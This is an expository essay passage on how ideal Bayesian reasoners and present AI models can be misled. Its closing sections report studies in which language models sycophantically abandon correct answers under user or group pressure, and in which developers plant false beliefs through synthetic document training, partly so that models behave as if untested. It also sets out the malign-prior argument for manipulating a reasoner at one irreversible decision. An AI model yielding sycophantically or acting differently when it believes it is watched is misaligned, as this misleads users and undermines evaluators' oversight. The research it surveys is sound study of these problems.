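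Mathematicians are still working out how small the discrepancy can be. Foster and Vohra's bound on the total after T days grows as T^(2/3). *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and Daskalakis, 2024) was the first paper to improve on this, by an unspecified amount, and proved that no method can guarantee slower growth than T^0.54389. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, October 2026) reduced the exponent to about 0.663. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound for a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower limit is about 1,800.

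A forecaster doesn't need the coin if calibration is defined less strictly. The usual definition treats days with a forecast of 69.9% separately from days with a forecast of 70%. Foster and Hart blend nearby forecasts, and show that a forecaster can then stay calibrated even if the enemy knows each forecast in advance. The reasoner in the table above comes to satisfy this looser standard, because its credences approach one half and the bridge is open half the time. Yet its squared error is at least 0.25 every day, whereas someone who had noticed the alternation would have had no error.

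So calibration is a much weaker achievement than accuracy. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, split the average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = calibration score + refinement score

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often the event happened when the forecaster gave that forecast. The refinement score measures how much the outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. If the bridge opens every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% has a calibration score of about 0 and a refinement score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% on days when it opens and 25% on the others is badly calibrated, with a score of 0.0625, but has a refinement score of 0. Most travelers would be better off with the second forecaster. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise, because anyone can achieve it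 without knowing anything about the weather.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner can't protect itself by randomizing its credence in a claim, because that credence is a single number that follows from its prior and its evidence. It can still toss a coin to decide what to announce or which road to take, and this may be useful, as it was for the Allies in Crawford's model when they chose where to land. Against an enemy that decides by tossing a fair coin, no method of forecasting can achieve an average squared error below 0.25.

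### When the truth depends on the credence

Suppose a completely reliable source tells the reasoner that the bridge will be open at noon if and only if the reasoner's credence in "open" is below one half at that time. If the reasoner knows its own credences, any credence it has at noon will conflict with what it knows. If its credence is below one half, it knows that the bridge is open, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is one half or higher, it knows that the bridge is closed, so its credence should be 0.

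Andy Egan and Adam Elga discussed predicaments like this in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005). They call someone who is reliably wrong about a subject an anti-expert. A reasoner can reasonably treat another person as an anti-expert and believe the opposite of what he says. But a coherent reasoner that knows its own credences can't regard itself as one. If its credence in a claim is 0.8, its credence that it is leaning the wrong way is 0.2, and its credence that it is leaning the wrong way can't exceed 0.5 for any claim. It therefore expects to be leaning the right way at least half the time, however bad its record.

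Egan and Elga conclude that people who find strong evidence that they are anti-experts on a subject should give up their opinions about it. This is good advice for a traveler who always takes the wrong turn, because the road doesn't change when he changes his mind. It is less useful at the bridge, because the enemy also responds to the new opinion.

A stable credence may exist if the truth responds gradually. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Alice is hoping for a promotion, but her boss is insecure and prefers candidates who lack confidence. She can't hide what she thinks. If her credence that she will be promoted is x, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. The only credence that matches the chance is 0.5. Her expected squared error with a credence of x is

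(1 − x) × (1 − x)² + x × x² = 1 − 3x + 3x²

This is 0.73 when x is 0.9 and has a minimum of 0.25 when x is 0.5. So the stable credence is the best Alice can have, and it would be calibrated if many people were in her position. But it is 0.5 away from the truth whether or not she gets the promotion, and no amount of evidence about her boss can improve her credence.

Greaves also describes the opposite case, in which Bob is about to jump over a chasm and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence is stable, and he will be exactly right if he is certain of either success or failure. Someone who convinced Bob that he would fall would cause him to fall without giving him a false belief.

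The bridge problem arises in another form for Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims. Some of these claims are true exactly when the algorithm gives them a probability below one half. Over a series of such claims, the algorithm assigns probabilities that approach one half, which is also the best Alice can do.

### Agents inside the hypotheses

A computer program can defeat a reasoner only if it can calculate or approximate the reasoner's credences. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way of predicting sequences that no program can defeat forever. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the modern version, in which the reasoner considers every program that could be generating its observations and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. This *universal prior* leads to correct predictions in the long run for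 every computable sequence, and it limits the total error along the way. If a 500-bit program generates the observations, the reasoner's surprisals will add up to at most about 500 bits. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprisal of about 10 bits, so the reasoner can give what it actually observes next a probability below that at most about 50 times.

However, nobody can compute the method's predictions. A computer can approximate the prior probability of a sequence from below by running more and more programs. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and that ratio may go up or down as the two approximations rise. Anyone using the method would have to stop at some point. Sterkenburg notes that if they used a computable rule to decide when to stop, the resulting predictions would no longer be reliable for every computable sequence.

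The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that even a reasoner able to use the universal prior exactly might be misled by agents inside its own hypotheses. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, set out the argument in more detail and added examples. It has roughly these steps:

1. A reasoner uses the universal prior to predict its observations, and makes an important decision on the basis of the prediction.
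2. Some short programs compute entire universes. Simple laws can have complicated results, and the prior doesn't penalize a program for taking a long time to run.
3. Intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes and gain control over much of their surroundings.
4. Some of them realize that reasoners elsewhere may be using the universal prior, and want to influence what those reasoners do.
5. They have a way to do so. One of the reasoner's hypotheses is a program that computes their universe and reads out the symbols at some easily described place in it. Whatever they write there becomes that hypothesis's prediction.
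6. They work out what the reasoner has observed and copy it correctly until the decision. Then they write whatever will lead to the choice they want.
7. Programs of this kind have enough weight, taken together, to compete with the program that describes the reasoner's own world.

The beings influence the reasoner only because it considers what they would do, and they never send it anything. People who discuss the argument call this an acausal attack. Up to the decision, the likelihood ratio between the manipulated program and the correct one is 1, as it was for the impostor who lied only on the last question. The limit on total error still holds, but a single error could be enough for them to succeed if the decision can't be reversed.

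The last step is the hardest to assess. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose for illustration that the correct program needs 300 bits for the laws of physics and 200 more to pick out the reasoner's instruments from everything else in the universe, for a total of 500. The manipulators' program might need 350 bits for their laws and 50 for a conspicuous place to write. They must also choose which reasoner to imitate. If they only care about observations on which something important depends, this might take just 60 bits, for a total of 460. Their program would then have 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times the weight of the correct one. If the choice took 140 bits instead of 60, their program would have about a trillionth of the correct one's weight.

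They also depend on the programming language. Sterkenburg stresses that changing the language can change the weight of a particular sequence by any factor, so the manipulators might dominate in one version of the universal prior and be negligible in another. Different groups of manipulators may also want different things, and some may prefer the reasoner to know the truth, so their efforts could partly cancel out.

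In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist questions the sixth step. The manipulators live inside one program, while the reasoner they want to influence weighs all programs. They would need to understand the prior well enough to control its predictions without having the power to use it themselves, and nostalgebraist doubts that this is possible. One reader replied that it is very common to understand a method without having the power to use it, because a problem can usually be solved by many methods of very different efficiency. For example, a chess player can see that a king and queen will beat a lone king without working through every possible game. This shows that the manipulators might find a shortcut, but not that one exists for the universal prior.

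Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, partly accepts the argument, which he had previously rejected. He points out that Solomonoff's reasoner doesn't expect to be running on a computer inside the world it is predicting, even though anything that predicts our universe is part of it. He thinks this mistake may give manipulators an opportunity, but he still has many reservations. A reader of Wyeth's post was not persuaded and expects the argument to fail at some step if someone tries to state it formally.

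David Matolcsi argued in 2024 that the weakness isn't specific to Solomonoff's prior, because any reasoner that takes seriously the possibility of living in a simulation has to consider what the simulators want it to observe next. On this view, a reasoner might think it likely that manipulators control its observations because its evidence supports this, and it would be misled only if it lived in an ordinary world. If he is right, choosing a less unusual prior would not remove the problem.

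The same reader of Wyeth's post noted that any machine we could build would have to use an approximation of the universal prior, and the argument may or may not apply to that approximation. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that no computable approximation behaves like the prior in the long run. An approximation that ran only short, fast programs would probably never run one that contained a civilization. But it would be computable, so an enemy who had a copy of it, had the same observations and controlled the bridge could make its predictions wrong every day.

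## What full memory and correct inference protect against

An enemy who can't predict a reasoner may still tamper with its memory, confuse it about what it has seen, or exhaust its computing power. The ideal reasoner is safe from some of these attacks because we assume it remembers everything and makes no errors of logic. But complete memory protects it less if it can't be sure its memories are genuine.

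### Forged memories

The philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a case of this kind in 2003. A traveler is on her way to Shangri-La, whose guardians toss a fair coin to choose her road. If it lands heads, she goes through the mountains and keeps her memories. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, and as she arrives the guardians replace her memory of the sea with a memory of the mountains. She knows all this in advance.

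The coin lands heads. While she is walking through the mountains, she is certain that it did. After she arrives she still remembers the mountains, but she would remember them whichever way the coin had landed:

P(heads | remembers mountains) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2

She should therefore stop being certain of heads, even though her certainty was justified and correct and nobody has altered her memory. If she trusted her memory, she would be right this time. But if she had come by the sea, trusting it would have made her just as certain of heads, and the guardians would have deceived her.

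Arntzenius presented the case as a problem for conditionalization, which can never lower a credence of 1. The online essay *Person moments make sense of anthropics* replies that his cases require only conditioning on evidence. The calculation above fits this reply because it starts from her credences before the journey and conditions on the memory she has now.

The traveler who came through the mountains has a complete and accurate memory, but she doesn't know that it is genuine. An ideal reasoner can keep everything it has learned only if it has both such a memory and the knowledge that it is genuine.

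Suppose that an honest messenger, who is right 90% of the time, reports on the bridge today, and the reasoner must choose a road tomorrow. There is a 10% chance that the enemy will get at its memory overnight and make it remember "open", whatever the messenger said. Then

P(remembers "open" | open) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91

P(remembers "open" | closed) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19

If the reasoner knows about this risk and remembers "open", its credence that the bridge is open should be 0.83, rather than the 0.9 it would have if it were sure the memory was genuine. So it has to treat its memory like a report from a messenger who might be an enemy agent.

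People can also use forgetting to deceive themselves. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow mentions someone who arranges for a friend to tell her in a year that she is popular, counting on having forgotten the arrangement by then, so that the remark will look like evidence. Someone with complete memory would remember why the friend was saying it and learn nothing from it.

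### Trusting one's future opinions

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should trust the credences they will have later. His *reflection principle* is

P(H | my later credence in H will be x) = x

A reasoner that knows it will be 90% confident tomorrow that the bridge is open should be 90% confident now. More generally, its prior should equal its expected posterior, which is the average of the credences it might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. An ideal reasoner follows this rule as long as it is sure that it will learn only truths, forget nothing and update correctly.

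The traveler in the mountains can't obey this principle, because she is certain of heads and knows that her credence will soon be 1/2. The principle also fails for a reasoner that knows about the enemy's plan today but will trust its memory completely tomorrow. There is a 55% chance that it will remember "open" and have a credence of 0.9, and a 45% chance that it will remember "closed" and have a credence of 0.1. Its expected credence tomorrow is therefore 0.54, although its credence today is 0.5. If it still took possible tampering into account tomorrow, its expected credence would be 0.5.

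According to van Fraassen (1995), most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would unbalance his mind. A modern example is a drug that makes people sure they can fly. Someone who expects to take it tonight has no reason to believe now that they will be able to fly. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the original principle to be about learning and other changes for the better, which would exclude such cases.

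Van Fraassen defended the principle with an argument about bets. The traveler in the mountains can foresee that in Shangri-La she will think $50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed tails. A bookmaker who saw her on the mountain road can wait until she arrives and sell her this worthless ticket, as long as she doesn't suspect that he saw her. Rescorla (2016) explains in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some philosophers conclude that arguments from bets made at different times must be flawed. That would be awkward for Bayesians, who use a similar argument to support conditionalization. Briggs (2009) answers in *Distorted Reflection* that some betting losses reveal incoherence, while others reveal only that a person has reason to distrust their future self. The traveler's loss is of the second kind, since she has not reasoned badly at any point.

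### When memory is too small

A reasoner with genuine memories may still have room for only a few of them. In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, Wilson (2014) analyzes a Bayesian that receives a series of informative signals, which may end at any time, and then chooses between two actions. Its memory has only a limited number of states. Wilson shows that the best rule for moving between these states can produce human failings such as stubbornness, confirmation bias, and polarization.

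Stubbornness can help a reasoner with limited memory. Suppose each report about the bridge is right 60% of the time, and the reasoner can remember only one of three words, "open", "unsure" or "closed". Each report moves it one step towards what the report says. After a long series of reports, if it guesses when unsure, it will be right about 63% of the time. If it instead ignores nine out of ten contrary reports, chosen at random, once it has reached "open" or "closed", it will be right about 68% of the time. This is because it spends less time unsure, and when it isn't unsure, it is right just as often as before. With complete memory, it would be almost certain of the truth.

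Wilson also proves that, under a certain condition, an extra memory state always helps. In this example, the best possible long-run accuracy is about 69% with three words and 77% with four.

An enemy can exploit a small memory without inventing anything. Under the simple rule, a reasoner that starts out unsure ends up unsure if it hears "open", "open", "closed", but ends at "open" if it hears "closed", "open", "open". The enemy therefore only needs to control the order of the reports. If the reasoner follows the stubborn rule, the enemy should try to speak first. Once one report has moved the reasoner to "closed", it takes an average of ten reports of "open" just to make it unsure. An ideal reasoner that knew the reports were independent and equally reliable would reach the same credence whatever their order.

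### Knowing what one has seen

Conditionalization also assumes that the reasoner knows what its evidence is. *Against strong bayesianism*, another online essay, points out that an ideal Bayesian is implicitly certain of this whenever it updates. Some philosophers think that even a rational person can be wrong about what their evidence is. On their view, someone who looks at a red wall in good light learns that it is red, while someone who looks at a white wall under a red lamp learns only that it looks red and can't tell that they have learned less.

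Salow argues that if this were so, people could arrange to be misled in any direction they liked. Suppose a man wants to believe that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do, and starts with a credence of 0.5 that they do. He asks a friend who knows the truth to show him a red wall if they like him, and a white wall under a red lamp if they don't. If they like him, he will learn that the wall is red, and his credence will rise to 1. If they don't, he will learn only that the wall looks red, which he expected anyway, so his credence will stay at 0.5 instead of falling.

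The friend can do even better by adding a bird call. The example similarly assumes that a real call proves there is a bird nearby, but that the reasoner can't tell it from a good imitation on a flute. If the reasoner is popular, the friend presents a red wall and a real bird. If not, the friend tosses a coin to decide which of the two to fake.

| What the friend presents | Prior | Credence in being popular afterwards |
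|---|---|---|
| Red wall, real bird (popular) | 1/2 | 1 |
| White wall under a red lamp, real bird (unpopular) | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Red wall, flute (unpopular) | 1/4 | 2/3 |

In the second row, the real bird rules out the flute, but the man can't rule out that the wall is red. This leaves only the first two rows, with odds of 2 to 1. The third row works the same way. His credence that he is popular is therefore certain to rise to at least 2/3.

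Salow thinks it is obvious that nobody could reassure himself like this. He concludes that rational people always know what is and isn't part of their evidence, which he calls the *access principle*. He also proves, more generally, that if the principle always holds, Bayesians who forget nothing cannot bias their own inquiries, and that any failure of the principle would let someone do so.

An ideal Bayesian reasoner can't expect to become more confident in a view by seeking only favorable evidence, because he takes into account how he selected it. If he reads only books that favor his view, he will expect them to contain favorable facts, and he should lose confidence if those facts are weaker than he expected. If he asks a friend to tell him only if he is popular, he should treat silence as evidence that he isn't.

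One reply to Salow is that the man gets evidence of his popularity but shouldn't become more confident, because he can't tell that he has it. This reply doesn't work for the bird call, since he knows in advance that his total evidence will support his popularity whatever happens. Another reply is that the wall's redness is no longer part of his evidence once he knows that the friend may have faked it. Salow doubts that this can be the difference, because we can make the fake as unlikely as we like. A third is to accept that people can bias their own inquiries. Salow admits that some will prefer this, because it seems that a rational person can be wrong about anything, including whether something they take as evidence is true. In *Elusive Externalism*, he develops a compromise on which the access principle has exceptions, but rational people can never suspect that they are exceptions.

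Salow's conclusion seems right for the ideal reasoner. If a real red wall and a fake one affect the reasoner in exactly the same way, it cannot respond to them differently. Its evidence in both cases is that the wall looked red. The man's trick therefore doesn't work on it, and nobody else can use such a trick to guarantee that its credence will rise. But if the friend used the lamp without telling anyone, a reasoner that thought such tricks were rare would wrongly become almost certain that the wall was red.

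### Working out what a selection means

When a sender chooses which facts to reveal, the ideal reasoner has to consider how the sender chose them. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Abram Demski argues that this can be impossible for any computer, even if the sender is honest and follows a very simple rule.

Demski considers a listener that gives some credence to every rule a computer could use to list statements. It believes that whatever the speaker says is true, and it never gives a statement and its negation credences that add up to more than 1. Suppose the speaker starts listing the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. A short program can produce this list by checking every possible proof in turn, so the speaker's next statement is easy to predict.

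After hearing enough theorems, the listener will be more than 50% confident that the speaker will eventually list every theorem. For any theorem T, the listener must then be more than 50% confident that the speaker will state T, and therefore that T is true, so its credence in the negation of T must be below 50%. A program that could calculate these credences could separate all the statements that the axioms prove from all those that they refute. Logicians have shown that no program can do this, so no program can calculate the listener's credences.

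Demski labels this a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and only sketches the proof. Some readers objected that the difficulty comes from having to foresee everything the speaker will ever say, not from selection as such. Demski agreed that the result could be presented better, but thought it was still a problem for the Bayesian treatment of selected evidence. Another reader suggested a listener that trusts only what the speaker has said or will say within the next thousand steps. A computer might be able to do this, but Demski found it unsatisfying that such a listener couldn't consider that the speaker might be perfectly honest.

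Correcting for selection can also be hard when there are only finitely many possibilities. Suppose a sender picks two large primes, makes sure that the smaller one ends in 1 if and only if the bridge is open, and announces only their product. A computer can easily simulate this sender, but finding the two primes may take far more computation than it can perform. The ideal reasoner knows the primes as soon as it hears the product, and so knows whether the bridge is open, but a real listener with exactly the right model of the sender may learn nothing about the bridge.

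### Learning logic by betting

Garrabrant and colleagues designed an algorithm, called *logical induction*, for a reasoner that can't see all the consequences of what it knows. The algorithm treats its credences as prices in a betting market, where the traders are computer programs that look for mistakes in the prices. Each day it includes more of these programs in its calculations and sets prices that leave them little to gain. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

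This guarantee implies several others. The algorithm's credence approaches 1 for every provable claim and 0 for every refutable one, and its credences are coherent in the limit. The algorithm also learns patterns before it can prove them. If a fast program produces an endless list of theorems, one a day, the algorithm will eventually give each new theorem a credence close to 1 on the day it appears, even if the proof would take far longer to find.

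Demski thinks logical induction may also cope with selected evidence without explicitly modeling the selection. In the three prisoners puzzle, the ideal reasoner must condition on the fact that the jailer said "b". A logical inductor could receive only the fact that b will die. If it faced a long series of such puzzles and always learned afterwards who had lived, it should still come to give prisoner a's death the correct credence of 2/3, because traders could profit from any other value.

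A sender that keeps using the same simple trick should therefore lose its influence eventually, provided the truth keeps coming out. But the guarantee doesn't limit how many mistakes the algorithm makes first. It also doesn't protect against an adviser who is honest for years and then lies once about something important.

### Doubting one's own logic

Most self-doubt is no problem for an ideal reasoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of an eyewitness who confidently identifies someone and then learns that eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident, especially under stress. An ideal reasoner would treat its eyesight as an instrument with an error rate and use this news to update its estimate of that rate.

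Doubts about logic are harder to deal with. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, imagines that he has just proved a theorem after having coffee with his friend Jocko. A colleague then tells him that Jocko has been slipping a drug into people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of people prone to errors in reasoning, and the only symptom most of them notice is sweaty palms, which Christensen has.

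Even if he is one of the lucky 1% and his proof is correct, he would be irrational to remain certain of T. If half of the proofs that affected people accept are wrong, he should be about 50% confident in this one. He can't cite his proof as evidence that he made no mistake, because people with faulty proofs could do the same.

But coherence requires him to give T a credence of 1, because T is a logical truth. Conditionalization can't lower this credence, since the probability of T given any evidence, including the news about the coffee, is still 1.

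A flawless reasoner may not need to worry about faulty proofs. The philosopher Schwarz argues in a blog post that an ideally rational agent doesn't use reasoning to learn new things, because she already knows everything that follows from what she knows. Christensen replies that a drug or a demon could make a falsehood seem as self-evident to her as a real theorem. A perfect record can't rule this out, because she might have made her first mistake today. She also can't establish her reliability by listing 10,000 theorems she is certain of and noting that all of them are true, because she would be relying on the same judgment she is trying to test.

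Christensen concludes that three ideals conflict for anyone who doesn't know everything: respecting logic, following the evidence about one's own reliability, and making one's other beliefs fit that evidence. He still regards coherence as an ideal, but thinks the best beliefs for a reasoner with limited information may not be fully coherent.

The ideal reasoner as defined here satisfies the first of these ideals completely, so nobody can make it doubt a theorem by falsely claiming that its coffee was drugged. A reasoner that balanced all three would lose confidence in T on hearing the story, even if its proof was perfect and the colleague had made the story up. But if the story were true and the drug had impaired its reasoning, a reasoner that refused to doubt its logic might remain certain of a falsehood.

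## How easily present AI systems are misled

No AI system is an ideal reasoner, but when nobody is trying to mislead them, the best ones now judge evidence about as well as expert human forecasters. In summer 2026 Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, which covered events from January to May, but it was about 20 points in spring 2025. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another test, which compares AI models with people who have outstanding forecasting records. A typical question in these contests is how many cars a company will deliver in a quarter, and nobody selects the evidence to mislead the programs.

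Researchers have tested what happens when somebody tries to mislead an AI system, mostly using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. When researchers speak of a model's beliefs, they usually mean the answers it gives or the confidence it expresses, and they leave open whether it believes anything the way people do.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

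An ideal reasoner can't predict the direction of its next change of mind, because its expected posterior equals its prior. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this rule to test six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned in writing about future events, about disputed opinions from an online forum, and about whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Another model read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how confident it sounded at each step. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the ratings:

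change in credence = M × earlier credence + constant

For a Bayesian, M should be 0. When a model reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged about 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for disputed opinions. If M is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.9 will move upwards by 0.08 more at each step, on average, than one that starts at 0.1. The models therefore tended to become more confident in whatever they already thought. Instructions to think critically hardly helped, lowering the average M from 0.075 to 0.072.

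An ideal reasoner is logically omniscient, so thinking alone wouldn't change its credences. A real system's cautious first guess might reasonably become firmer as it thinks, but then the firmer forecasts should be better. He and colleagues found instead that the combinations with a larger M forecast worse. Always answering 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25, and the error was slightly below that with M near 0 but above it with M at about 0.04. Nobody had given these models misleading evidence, so their entrenchment was an error of inference. It is unclear whether this error persists in the programs that tied with the professionals in 2026, since the older models were barely better than chance at the same kind of task.

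Errors in the ratings may also have hidden some of the entrenchment. If the rater puts a model's first credence 0.1 too high, the next change will appear 0.1 too low, which lowers M. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same test to AI agents that choose experiments, and corrects for this by using the agent's belief from one round earlier.

Training can improve the inference. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a model to make recommendations from a few observations. A model trained on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian program came close to Bayesian behavior, closer than a model trained on the true answers. One likely reason is that the program's output, unlike the true answer, reflects how much the evidence supported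 a conclusion. The first model also encoded the quantities in Bayes's rule in its middle layers and made some use of them. Transferring its beliefs to the second model carried over part of its advantage.

*BASIL* (2025) uses another method, which needs no optimal program. It asks a model for its prior, likelihoods and posterior, checks which posteriors agree best with Bayes's rule, and trains the model on 600 of the best. Both methods train a model to draw the right conclusion from its assumptions, but neither trains it to judge which sources to trust.

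### Yielding to a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often give up a correct judgment when a unanimous group contradicts them. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran a similar experiment on 23 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model first answered a question alone. It then answered again after reading that other models all agreed on a different answer, which was wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that the models exchanged for the group's:

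| What the other models say | General knowledge | Hard science | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gives the wrong answer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Four give the wrong answer | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four give it and stress their certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four give it with a short reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had kept when only one other model disagreed. When four disagreed, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on general knowledge questions and 34.4% on hard science questions.

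A model is sometimes right to give way to a group. Suppose it is 90% confident in one of four answers, and four peers all name the same alternative. If each peer is independently right 70% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, the likelihood ratio in favor of their answer is 7⁴, or 2,401. The model should switch and be about 99% confident. If the four are copies of one program and always agree, the ratio is only 7, and the model should keep its own answer but lower its confidence to 75%. As with the three messengers from the bridge, the right response depends on whether the sources are independent. A model that switches may be reasoning correctly from a prior that trusts its peers too much, while the experimenters control what evidence it sees.

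Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model adopted a correct answer from the group after getting the question wrong alone. They tested five kinds of instruction meant to make models resist the group, all requiring an immediate answer. Whenever an instruction clearly improved resistance to wrong groups, it also made models less open to correct ones. On general knowledge, the most effective of the five raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points and lowered openness by 15.3. Reasoning step by step before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and openness by 9.6, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. On hard science and recall, it had the same trade-off as the instructions. Working out the answer gives a model evidence that the group doesn't control, which an instruction to be stubborn does not provide.

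Other experiments found changes of mind that are harder to defend. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models wrong answers that seven other participants had all agreed on. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. When the prompt assigned a model to "Group Blue" without explaining what the groups were, it followed a wrong majority from its own group 16.4% of the time, but a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. The colors gave no evidence of who was likely to be right, so an ideal reasoner that knew this would have ignored them.

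Adding one participant who gave the correct answer didn't reliably help either. Averaged over several kinds of group, models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time, and 21.4% of the time when someone from the other group gave the right answer. This looks like an error of inference, because it's hard to think of a sensible prior on which hearing the right answer from one more person should make the wrong one more convincing. Step-by-step reasoning halved the basic rate to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group membership.

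### When the user disagrees

A single user can also change a model's answer by objecting to it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories. Each model judged whether an action was wrong, and the user then either stated the opposite opinion or expressed doubt without giving an opinion. Huang and Zhang compared how often the model changed its verdict with how often it did so when the user simply asked again. The differences, in percentage points, for four of the models were:

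| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite view | User mildly doubts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across the models, yielding to an opinion was almost uncorrelated with yielding to a doubt. The newer Sonnet 5 yielded to an opinion much more often than Sonnet 4.6 did, but to a doubt less often. Claude Opus 5 hardly yielded at all, even on stories where its own verdict varied from one attempt to the next.

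The other models moved most on such borderline stories, which is reasonable, since a little evidence should tip a credence near one half. But Sonnet 5 also changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often on stories where it had given the same answer all 21 times. These are moral judgments, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily worse. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have correct answers. One model recalculated when challenged and corrected its mistakes, while another gave up correct answers without any written work.

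Longer conversations can produce larger shifts. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5 ended with a different stated view in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Yet when asked to act on the same issues, both models changed their behavior in about 40% of cases. How firmly a system defends its opinions may therefore be a poor guide to how easily its behavior can be steered. Even without any debate, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated political views after reading long texts from the opposing side.

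A shift of this kind may be a proper response to good arguments, but it is harder to excuse when the claims are false and the model started with the right answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), Huang, Kwak and An had six older models answer yes-or-no questions, then argued against the correct answers for up to four rounds. On average across three subjects, the smallest model resisted about 3.5% of the time and GPT-4o-mini about 72%. Asking the models to state their confidence made them give way sooner. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models over three rounds and found that the first round had the most effect.

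Studies disagree on whether larger models are harder to mislead. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that larger models and those built to reason are harder to persuade. But in experiments by Huang and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters resisted 49% of the time, while a version ten times larger resisted only 33% of the time. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation to size, but models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge gave way less often (a correlation of −0.64). Across the test's 57 subjects, the correlation between accuracy and yielding was stronger, at −0.92.

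Competence therefore protects a model mainly where it can check a claim for itself. It helps less with a name or a date, which the model has to remember or get from someone else. A group also seems able to move a model only so far in one step. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the leading models it tested conformed, but only negligibly when the group's answer was far from their own. It warns that a series of small, plausible steps might move them further.

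### False facts planted in training

Developers can change what a model believes more thoroughly than any user can, because they control its training. In one method, *synthetic document fine-tuning*, an AI system writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and the developers train the model further on them. Researchers do this partly for safety tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, so it can be useful to make it believe it isn't being tested.

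Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how deeply models hold such beliefs. They planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion parameters, using 40,000 each of invented documents and ordinary web pages per claim. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as programming an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, and whether it defended the claim against criticism.

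The model kept most of its false beliefs when it was told that its training had included something false and instructed to answer from first principles. It also kept most of them through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. More thinking made little difference. In one example, a reasoning model recalled that 350°F was the common advice, considered both that and 450°F, and chose 450°F.

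Training established claims less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of disbelief in the model's internal activity, and could distinguish most of the planted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's training data ended.

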